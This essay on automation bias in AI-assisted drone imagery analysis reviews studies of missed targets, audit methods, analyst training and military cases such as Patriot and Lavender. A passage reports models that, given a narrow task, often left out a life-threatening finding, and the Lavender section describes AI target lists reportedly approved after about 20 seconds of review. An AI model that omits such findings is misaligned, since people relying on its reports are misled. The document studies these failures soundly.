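Sometimes the target is visible but has no cue, like the motorcycle that crosses a field on the raw feed without a box around it. The analyst could still notice it. If she works from alerts alone, the system never shows her the truck that scored 0.55, so paying closer attention won't help and somebody has to open the discarded data. The object may also belong to a class that developers didn't train the model to find. A lower threshold won't help much then, because the score measures how closely something resembles the objects in the training images.

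How much an analyst can conclude from the absence of alerts depends on which of these risks she has in mind. Suppose a patrol leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a truck on the road ahead, and the filter finds 80 percent of trucks. Out of 100 such roads, ten have a truck and the filter flags eight of them. Two of the 92 roads without an alert therefore have a truck, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If he instead thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a motorcycle, and the model has no class for motorcycles, the chance stays at 10 percent. It also stays there if the feed failed an hour ago, yet he hears the same "no alerts" in all three cases.

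### Gauges with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the standard experiment on unannounced events in 1999. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching four gauges and a map. About every 40 seconds, an event such as a gauge entering its red zone required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

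Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events, according to Aviation Today (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives averages of 2.44 and 0.18 misses out of six, which match those percentages. The 3 percent somewhat understates the unaided students' errors, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly to the other group, students without it failed to respond correctly 18 percent of the time.

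The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those who didn't. The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when the real figure was 94 percent. So people can rely too much on a system they think is worse than it is, and telling analysts the filter's miss rate may not be enough to make them look for misses.

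Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify the aid's instructions. Others were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Nothing reduced the number of unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Students who were taught about automation bias made fewer errors when the aid's instructions were wrong, averaging 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84.

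The "Verify" prompt only appeared when the aid announced something, so its failure to reduce these misses is not surprising. A second crew member didn't reduce them either, which is more surprising, but that person also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The result may not hold for a colleague whose only job is to look for misses.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both novices and experts showed complacency when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

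### Looking at the box and missing the rest

Cues can make people worse at finding uncued targets. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 participants, half of them military, searched hilly terrain in a virtual-reality room for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to half of these targets. The terrain sometimes also contained a nuclear device, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else. The cues helped them find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. This distraction was weaker when the cue followed the target's position in the scene than when it stayed in a fixed place on the display.

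Participants were also generally better at finding expected targets, whatever their priority, so the unexpected nuclear device was harder to find even without the arrow. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, the thesis on uncued targets, reports very similar results when participants searched in virtual reality.

Maltz and Shinar (2003) studied searches for camouflaged targets in natural terrain. According to Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, cues helped more in difficult searches, but people in those searches also overlooked more of what lay outside the cues. This matters because organisations usually buy such software for difficult searches.

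Müller and colleagues then used eye tracking to find out where people look. In the second of their two experiments, 30 participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a fractured one. Before each tray, a message stated whether the software had classified it as faulty. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault, but the box was sometimes around an intact bar. The table covers the trays that really had a fault:

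| Software's output | Wrong answers: message only | Wrong answers: with boxes | Looked at the fault: message only | Looked at the fault: with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", box on the fault | 33% | 2% | 74% | 94% |
| "Faulty", box on an intact bar | 29% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| "Okay", no box | 43% | 51% | 69% | 68% |

A box in the wrong place nearly doubled the error rate. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the tray instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault less often. They apparently checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the whole tray was fine.

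The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. But participants in both conditions had just read that the chocolate was okay, so the result doesn't show that people are safe when the software finds nothing. Müller and colleagues would have needed a condition with no message to measure the effect of reading that the chocolate was okay.

The last row also suggests that looking at a fault isn't enough to catch it. With boxes available, participants failed to look at the fault on 32 percent of these trays but gave the wrong answer on 51 percent, so on at least 19 percent they looked at the fault and still passed the tray. They may not have noticed the fault, or they may have noticed it and accepted the software's verdict.

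The study was not much like a real watch, since its participants came from a university's volunteer pool and two thirds of the trays were faulty. Still, the wrong boxes did harm even on tidy trays with no lookalikes to confuse anyone.

### Cancers that the software didn't mark

The best evidence from professionals comes from breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 trained readers judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose many cancers that the software had missed. The software had placed no marks on nine of the 30 cancer cases and had marked only the wrong places on another 11.

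The readers did so badly that Alberdi and colleagues wondered whether the cases were simply too hard. They therefore gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. The table shows how often readers decided to recall the patient for further tests:

| Cancers | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
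| Not marked | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without them, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33 and 54 percent, though these are based on only five cancers.

The researchers also couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Readers without the software recalled more patients in every row, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. They also recalled 14 percent of the healthy patients, against 10 percent in the other group, so they may have been more willing to recall people in general. That probably explains only part of the difference, because the gap is 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones.

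Another mammography study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Patient Care Online reports that radiologists identified 37.4 percent of the cancers that the software did not mark when they read without it, and 30.1 percent when they read with it. The software made almost no difference for the cancers it did mark.

The readers who used the software knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had missed roughly 30 percent of the cancers. In Alberdi's experiment it missed two thirds, and nobody had warned them. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten thought the software's marks were more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. An imagery team could make the same mistake. If a filter starts missing trucks after the snow melts, the analysts may mainly notice that they have fewer alerts to clear.

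Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have seen something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, although its developers designed it to point out places to look, not to judge what was there. The second explanation fits the cases where people looked at the fault in a chocolate tray and still passed the tray. Relying on the absence of marks can even be reasonable, because the software usually put about two marks on a case, many of them on healthy tissue, so their absence could be more informative than their presence.

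The readers were told to study the films before looking at the software's marks. But the printouts on which they recorded their findings already showed the marks, so nothing enforced the order.

### Hazards outside the assigned task

A detection model with 38 classes cannot report anything outside those classes. Language models that can also interpret images may leave out a danger that nobody asked about, even though they can describe almost anything.

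Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule, which is a small growth in the lung, and an unrelated emergency such as trapped air pressing on the lung and heart. Four models received each description with three different instructions. When asked for all significant findings, they reported the emergency about 100 percent of the time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it much less often:

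| Model | Emergency reported during the nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

In the third instruction, Shin told the models to report only the nodule, so it isn't surprising that none reported the emergency. The results in the table are more worrying, because a request for a nodule work-up doesn't forbid mentioning another finding that may be life-threatening.

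Shin also tested images, by adding a star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asking the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but it nearly always did when asked to describe everything. (Two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays and two were duplicates, but removing these didn't change the direction of the results.)

Shin responds to the objection that the models were only following instructions by arguing that people miss things for the same reason. In one experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on it, though many had looked straight at the gorilla. In another, 11 of 12 eye doctors missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

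The comparison describes the behaviour fairly, but the remedy is easier for a model because somebody can ask it a second, open question about the same data. In 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate model review the case without the narrow task, and it restored every finding the first had left out. On a real feed, an open question would presumably also produce many irrelevant remarks, such as mentions of goats and parked tractors, which somebody would have to read.

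These results come from one researcher, language models did the scoring, and all four models now have stronger successors. Shin found that the problem ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, and one flagship model reliably reported the hazards anyway. A unit can run the same test on its own model by collecting images that contain both a truck and something more dangerous. It would ask the model once to count the trucks and once to report everything of military interest, then compare how often the danger appears in each set of answers.

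### A random sample of the discarded tiles

In the tile example, the high threshold finds 80 of the day's 100 targets. The other 20 are somewhere among about 999,000 discarded tiles. The obvious way to look for them is to open a random sample. If *s* is the share of the discarded tiles that the analyst opens, the chance that at least one of the 20 targets is among them is roughly

*chance = 1 − (1 − s)²⁰*

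A sample of 1,000 tiles takes one analyst a little over eight hours, at 30 seconds a tile, and has about a 2 percent chance of containing a target. For a 95 percent chance, the team would need to open about 139,000 tiles, which would take roughly 1,160 hours, and the analyst would still have to recognise the target. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets when targets were rare, though they were far more common than they are here. At that miss rate, the team would need to open about 199,000 tiles.

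The team therefore learns very little about rare targets from a clean sample. If 1,000 random tiles contain no target, the team can be 95 percent confident that at most about three in a thousand discarded tiles contain one, which still allows for about 3,000 missed targets in the day's discarded tiles. If the team audited 1,000 tiles every day, it would need about 150 days to have a 95 percent chance of opening even one tile with a target.

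Random samples are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose the tiles come from 50 cameras and the analyst opens 20 from each. If one lens has fogged over, she will notice within the first two tiles from that camera. If the discarded tiles include 5,000 pictures of a vehicle that the model can't recognize, about five will be in her sample. A random sample will hardly ever contain a missile launcher, but it is still worth taking because the model doesn't affect which tiles are selected.

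### Just below the threshold

An analyst who wants to find as many missed trucks as possible should start with the highest-scoring discarded tiles. In the example, the first 1,000 tiles below the threshold contain about six of the 20 missed trucks. Checking them takes a day, as does checking the random sample, which has a 2 percent chance of containing a missed truck.

Continuing down to the low threshold would find 15 of the 20, but reading all 9,100 or so tiles every day is the same as lowering the threshold, and takes the same 76 hours. A team that can't afford this can read a random tenth of them and estimate the rest:

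*missed targets ≈ targets found / share of tiles opened*

If about 910 tiles contain two targets, there are probably around 20 among all 9,100. With only two finds, this is a very rough estimate, and the real number could be from a few to about 70. Several weeks of results would narrow that range.

This method fails for unfamiliar objects. A truck half hidden by netting may score 0.55 because the visible half still resembles a truck. A new launcher built to look like a shipping container may score 0.03, along with hundreds of thousands of empty fields. The calculation depends on all targets resembling those in the training images. A team could spend 76 hours checking images below the threshold, find 15 trucks and consider the audit a success without checking any images that scored as low as the launcher.

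### Where the sensors disagree

A second sensor can point to discarded tiles that deserve another look. The earlier example used radar to confirm alerts from the camera. Here, the team looks for tiles where the radar detects something and the camera's filter has raised no alert. Suppose again that the radar detects 90 percent of targets, gives a false detection on 1 percent of empty tiles, and makes mistakes unrelated to the camera's. The team can then compare several searches:

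| Discarded tiles that the analyst opens | Number of tiles | Hours | Missed targets found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 8 | 0.02 on average |
| Highest camera scores | 1,000 | 8 | 6 |
| All scores down to the low threshold | 9,100 | 76 | 15 |
| All radar detections | 10,000 | 83 | 18 |
| Radar detections with scores above the low threshold | 105 | 1 | 13 or 14 |

The last search takes little effort, and a team with a suitable radar should probably run it every day. But it only finds objects that the camera's model gives a middling score. To find objects the model doesn't recognise, the analyst should also check tiles where the radar detects something strongly and the camera score is very low. Most of these will be sheds and scrap metal, but a launcher disguised as a container could be among them.

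Two sensors also make it possible to estimate how many targets both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that analysts check every detection from both sensors on one day. The camera has found 80 real targets, the radar 90, and 72 of these are the same. The estimated total is

*80 × 90 / 72 = 100*

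Together, the sensors have found 98 different targets, so about two have escaped both. The estimate will be too low if the same things defeat both sensors. For example, neither will detect a truck in an underground garage, so the estimate will leave it out. Checking all the radar detections also takes more than 80 hours, so this is something to do a few times a year.

A second model that reads the same image is cheaper than a second sensor. It may make the same mistakes as the first model, so it is more useful if it is given a different task, such as the open question in Shin's experiment. Even then, a model that found something unusual in 1 percent of the discarded tiles would give the analysts another 10,000 tiles to open each day.

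### Watching without the software

An analyst can also turn off the boxes and alerts for a while and watch the raw feed. The students in Skitka's experiment missed only 3 percent of events when they worked without alerts, but an event happened every 40 seconds. An unaided analyst will miss a larger share on a road where a truck passes twice a day.

She also can't watch much of the video. If ten drones record 80 hours during her shift, half an hour of watching covers 0.6 percent of it. This is no better than a random sample for counting misses. But because she sees the scene continuously, she can notice things a single tile wouldn't show, such as that the market is empty on a market day or that the same motorcycle has passed three times.

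It makes sense to choose the time and place by how much harm a miss would do. Half an hour on the road a patrol will use that afternoon is more useful than half an hour on a randomly chosen hillside. The supervisor should still pick some periods at random, or the team will only check the places it already worries about.

Conklin and colleagues want a submarine's crew to review a sample of suppressed alerts. They argue that the interruption would also keep people from approving everything the system does, but they have not tested this.

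### Working back from later events

Some misses are discovered without anyone looking for them. A patrol finds a truck that nobody reported, or a launcher fires from a valley where the software had raised no alerts all week. Someone can then go back to the recordings and check how the software scored the object. If the truck scored 0.58, the threshold was too high to catch it, whereas a score of 0.04 means the model didn't recognise it. There may also be no recording, because the camera was pointing elsewhere or a network link was down. Each of these failures has a different remedy, and the analyst had no way to tell them apart at the time.

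For breast screening services, an established source of such cases is *interval cancers*, which doctors discover between two rounds of screening. The British trial that preceded Alberdi's experiment included 20 of them, which a panel of radiologists had classified as missed after reviewing the earlier images.

Working back can uncover kinds of object that nobody thought to look for, which is its great advantage over reading the tiles near the threshold. But it comes too late for the event that prompted it, and it only covers targets that somebody eventually discovers, so it will miss a launcher that an enemy moves through the valley and never fires.

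Hindsight can also make a miss look more avoidable than it was. Once a reviewer knows where the truck stood, she may see it in a few dark pixels. But when Alberdi and colleagues told six experienced readers exactly where the cancers were, at least two of the six still couldn't see anything for five of the cancers, even with a magnifying glass. If people who know the answer can't see the target, a better filter for the same images probably wouldn't have helped, and the unit needs a different sensor. If they can see it, the supervisor could mix the tile into a set of ordinary ones to find out whether analysts who don't know the answer can spot it too.

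None of this is possible if the system deletes the video it filters out. Keeping all the video may cost too much, but the scores, the times and the state of each camera take up very little space, so a team could keep those permanently. It could keep the video for as long as its misses have usually taken to come to light. If most are found within two months, deleting the video after two weeks would destroy much of the evidence.

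## Staffing the watch and training the analysts

Most analysts could follow the five steps for checking an alert and read a few hundred discarded tiles at ten in the morning, but they also have to do it at four in the morning, in their third month of watching the same road, after hundreds of correct alerts. Psychologists have studied how long people can sustain this kind of attention since the 1940s. Air-defence crews have learned some of the same lessons after shooting down the wrong aircraft.

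### The first half hour

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. His participants watched a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and reported whenever it made a double step. Mackworth reported in 1948 that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all reduced it.

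Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That overstates his result, since people who lose a tenth of their accuracy still catch most of the signals. But the drone-video analysts who stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time kept watch for far longer than Mackworth tested.

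The decline also depends on the task. In a later simulation of air traffic control, 48 men watched a radar display for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour. Those who had 16 targets on the screen took longer and longer to notice the signals, while those with four or eight showed no decline. So a display with few targets isn't always the worst, and a supervisor can't assume that half an hour is the right limit for every screen.

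These experiments have little bearing on an analyst who clears an alert every four minutes, because she is making decisions all the time. The experiments apply more closely to a colleague who watches an unfiltered feed of an empty road or examines a random sample of discarded tiles. Those jobs are also the most likely to reveal what the software has missed.

### Steady software and a second task

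Software that watches the gauges for people creates another problem. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Participants knew that the software would miss some faults and that they were responsible for catching those.

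Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the software was steady, always catching 14 of the 16 or always catching nine. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People with the steady software caught far fewer for most of the two hours. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people who had worked with steady software improved, but they never caught up with the others.

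When the software's performance was steady, people became just as complacent if it missed seven faults in every 16 as if it missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving in the same way.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two such experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, a gap opened between how well people caught misses by software of steady reliability and by software of alternating reliability. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. People seem to have neglected the gauges in the other trials because they were busy with the joystick and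 the fuel.

That seems to contradict Mackworth, whose participants also had only one thing to watch and still got worse. The results may differ because the sessions were short and the software failed every few minutes. A filter that misses 20 targets among a million tiles gives an analyst far fewer failures to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also cause trouble with software that is 99 percent reliable, but they didn't test it.

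It is safer to vary the analyst's tasks than to vary the filter's performance on purpose. Bainbridge advises against raising a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would then stop trusting it. She cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

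### What Bainbridge thought was ironic

Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and power stations, and her paper is an argument with no experiment of her own. In her account, the designer thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever he can specify. The operator is left with the rest, and has to notice when the automation goes wrong and then take over.

An operator needs skill to take over from an automated system, but skill fades when people don't use it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and the task then demands more skill than usual.

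The operator also needs knowledge of how the plant behaves. According to Bainbridge, people develop this by acting and seeing the results, and they can recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice isn't enough. Finally, the operator needs to understand what the plant is doing at the moment. People who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

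Companies install automation because it decides better or faster than a person, yet they ask a person to monitor it and check whether its decisions are right. She can't follow the decisions in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A common remedy is to make her keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

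Two of Bainbridge's conclusions apply to an imagery watch. She noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. An analyst who searched raw drone video for years before Maven knows what a truck under netting looks like, but a recruit who has only seen trucks already boxed by the software may not. Nobody will notice this gap until the software fails to box a truck. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, since its operators get the least practice on the job. Organizations tend to spend less on training for such systems, because rare failures make it seem less necessary.

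Clearing alerts exercises only part of an imagery analyst's skill. Bainbridge grants that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and imagery analysts do have frequent alerts. But an analyst who opens 120 alerts a day gets a lot of practice in deciding whether a boxed object is a truck and none in searching an image without a box or noticing that a village is too quiet.

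### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the live video, much as a detection model marks trucks. After it was introduced, the 19 doctors, all experienced, did some examinations with it and some without.

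The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true fall could be anywhere from about two to ten points.

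The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer growths. The doctors were also much busier, because the centres' total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

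If the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill, since three months is very little time for experts to lose a skill. A doctor who has grown used to a box appearing around each growth may move her eyes less, or wait for the box, even when the software is off. People can probably regain a habit faster than a skill. Either way, the study raises doubts about recommending regular unaided practice. The doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most imagery units would allow, and their results still fell.

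### Letting trainees see the system fail

Trainers usually tell analysts that the software makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that telling people this worked less well than letting them experience its mistakes. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss a fault, while the others were only told that it might fail.

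Trainees who had experienced misses later watched more closely for faults that raised no alarm, and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did, and the training did not reduce their commission errors. In a companion experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, although some still accepted a wrong one.

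People apparently learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A trainee who has seen the filter miss a truck will look harder at quiet feeds, but she may still report drainpipes as a gun if the system labels them that way. So an exercise should include at least one example of each failure the unit expects: a missed vehicle, a wrong label, an outdated database entry, and a feed that has died without warning. The trainee should commit to an answer before anyone reveals the failure, or she will believe she would have caught it.

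These were small, short experiments, and they can't show whether the effect lasts through months in which the software is nearly always right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, that is compatible with the Berlin results, where training reduced one kind of error and left another unchanged. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did, but nobody knows how much of the difference was due to their training.

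The timing of failures may also matter. In *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, participants worked with an aid for different lengths of time before it failed, and some had already seen it fail once. A failure influenced participants more than a run of successes did.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, looked for similar effects in a simulated security operations centre. Participants worked through a sequence of alerts with an AI that recommended a severity level for each. Some alerts were clear, some borderline and some deliberately misleading. One group accepted more and more recommendations and spent less and less time on each. Another group became sceptical after an early mistake and kept overriding the AI even when it was right. Participants who settled into either pattern tended to stay in it. Participants were also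 more likely to accept a recommendation in assertive language than a hedged one.

The paper's evidence that early misleading advice makes people more sceptical is too weak to be a strong argument for planning a new analyst's first week carefully. The paper doesn't state how many people took part or how large the differences were, and some participants were not security analysts. It also compares people who met misleading advice early with people who didn't, although it says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. Perhaps the groups differed in whether they noticed the early mistake. If so, the sceptics may already have been careful checkers before they saw it.

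A supervisor could still apply the modest version of the finding with little effort, by including errors in a recruit's first hundred alerts at roughly the rate she will meet later. She would learn to trust the system too much if she saw a perfect demonstration, or too little if she spent a week on trick cases.

### Two shootdowns in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless somebody stops it (a human "on the loop"). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

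John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on what had gone wrong with the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the problem to Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar is a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Early guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode, but the mode seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

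After that war, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, the mistake Bainbridge had warned about. The training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called rote drills. Soldiers learned to carry out procedures quickly, and their units certified them for doing so. Hawley thinks this made the crews "brittle" in the same way as the software, because both could handle only situations somebody had foreseen.

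The second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before every shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby so that none could fire. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that crews should prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker detected no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18 instead.

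The board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A general asked him how to establish vigilance at the right time when the job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that nobody can expect people who monitor automation to sustain vigilance, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

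Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness. But an Army specialist who investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley also credits the Army with some improvements. It now accepts that the system can be wrong, and it teaches trainees to question how the system has classified a track. Yet when he wrote, the training was still hardly any longer, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003.

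### The same kind of machine in the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships as Patriot, and it can also fire by itself. In their study of automation accidents, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. On a Navy ship, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also teaches them that the equipment may fail.

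Kahn and colleagues count three Patriot friendly-fire incidents in 2003, where Hawley counts two. The third was an attack on a Patriot battery that somebody mistook for an enemy one. More importantly, Hawley describes crews who relied on automatic mode, while Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If Kahn and colleagues are right, having a person confirm the shot did not stop the Army from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

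The Navy's approach has not prevented disaster either. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

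The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most, but not all, of this. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner climbed steadily after take-off and sent a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. However, Aegis recorded data, and the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. At first they labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". One operator then reported a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield.

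The crew misread one correct reading and attached another to the wrong aircraft, so they did not simply override a machine that had the right answer. The investigators attributed much of this to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack that the crew expected. The large screens also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude figures on a small readout while the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

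Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation. It seems to me a better example of poor situation awareness, since there is little sign that anyone considered the altitude reading and rejected it.

Another weakness of teaching people to distrust equipment is that they can doubt it and still follow a rule that makes them more likely to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the device that interrogates transponders may malfunction, but it also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy.

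These cases don't show which service's organisation is safer. The Army's two shootdowns killed three people and the Navy's one killed 290, but the crews faced different threats in different wars. Good training sometimes teaches people to leave the automation alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft better without their input. An analyst likewise needs to know on which terrain the model outperforms her, as well as where it fails.

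### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, the system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat the output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

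The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

The officers were anonymous and the military had an interest in denying their story, so neither account is conclusive. The accounts may not conflict, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice. A record of which sources each analyst opened, how long she spent on them and how many names she rejected would show whether the required examinations took place.

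If the officers' account is right, the problem was partly the short time and partly what the check covered. An analyst can do a good check in 20 seconds if she has a link to the right moment in the video, as in the example of the drainpipes. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who had a militant's old phone. If one name in ten was wrong, as the sample suggested, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and the check could have missed most of them.

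### What a supervisor can change

Researchers have studied how long an analyst should watch a screen at a stretch for longer than they have studied any other choice a supervisor makes. Half an hour is a sensible starting point for raw video, though a unit should measure how quickly its own analysts' performance declines, because this varies with the display. Two analysts can still work a full shift by swapping every half hour, so that one watches the feed while the other clears alerts. Covering one feed day and night this way takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time analysts before allowing for leave and sickness. About half of those hours go to clearing alerts, which somebody would have to do anyway.

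Such a swap also gives the person at the feed a single task, and participants in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues caught nearly everything when they had only one task. A supervisor loses that advantage by asking her to answer the phone and write up the previous shift while she watches the feed.

With rotation, however, an analyst who needs 15 minutes to learn what is happening on a road, as Bainbridge's operators did with their plant, spends half of each turn catching up. The two analysts should therefore stay with the same road and trade tasks, so that the one who clears its alerts already knows what the other has been watching. When shifts change, a 15-minute overlap would serve the same purpose. Over longer periods, Hawley's account supports keeping people in the job. A unit that moves its analysts on after a year loses them at about the time they have learned what is normal in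 their valley.

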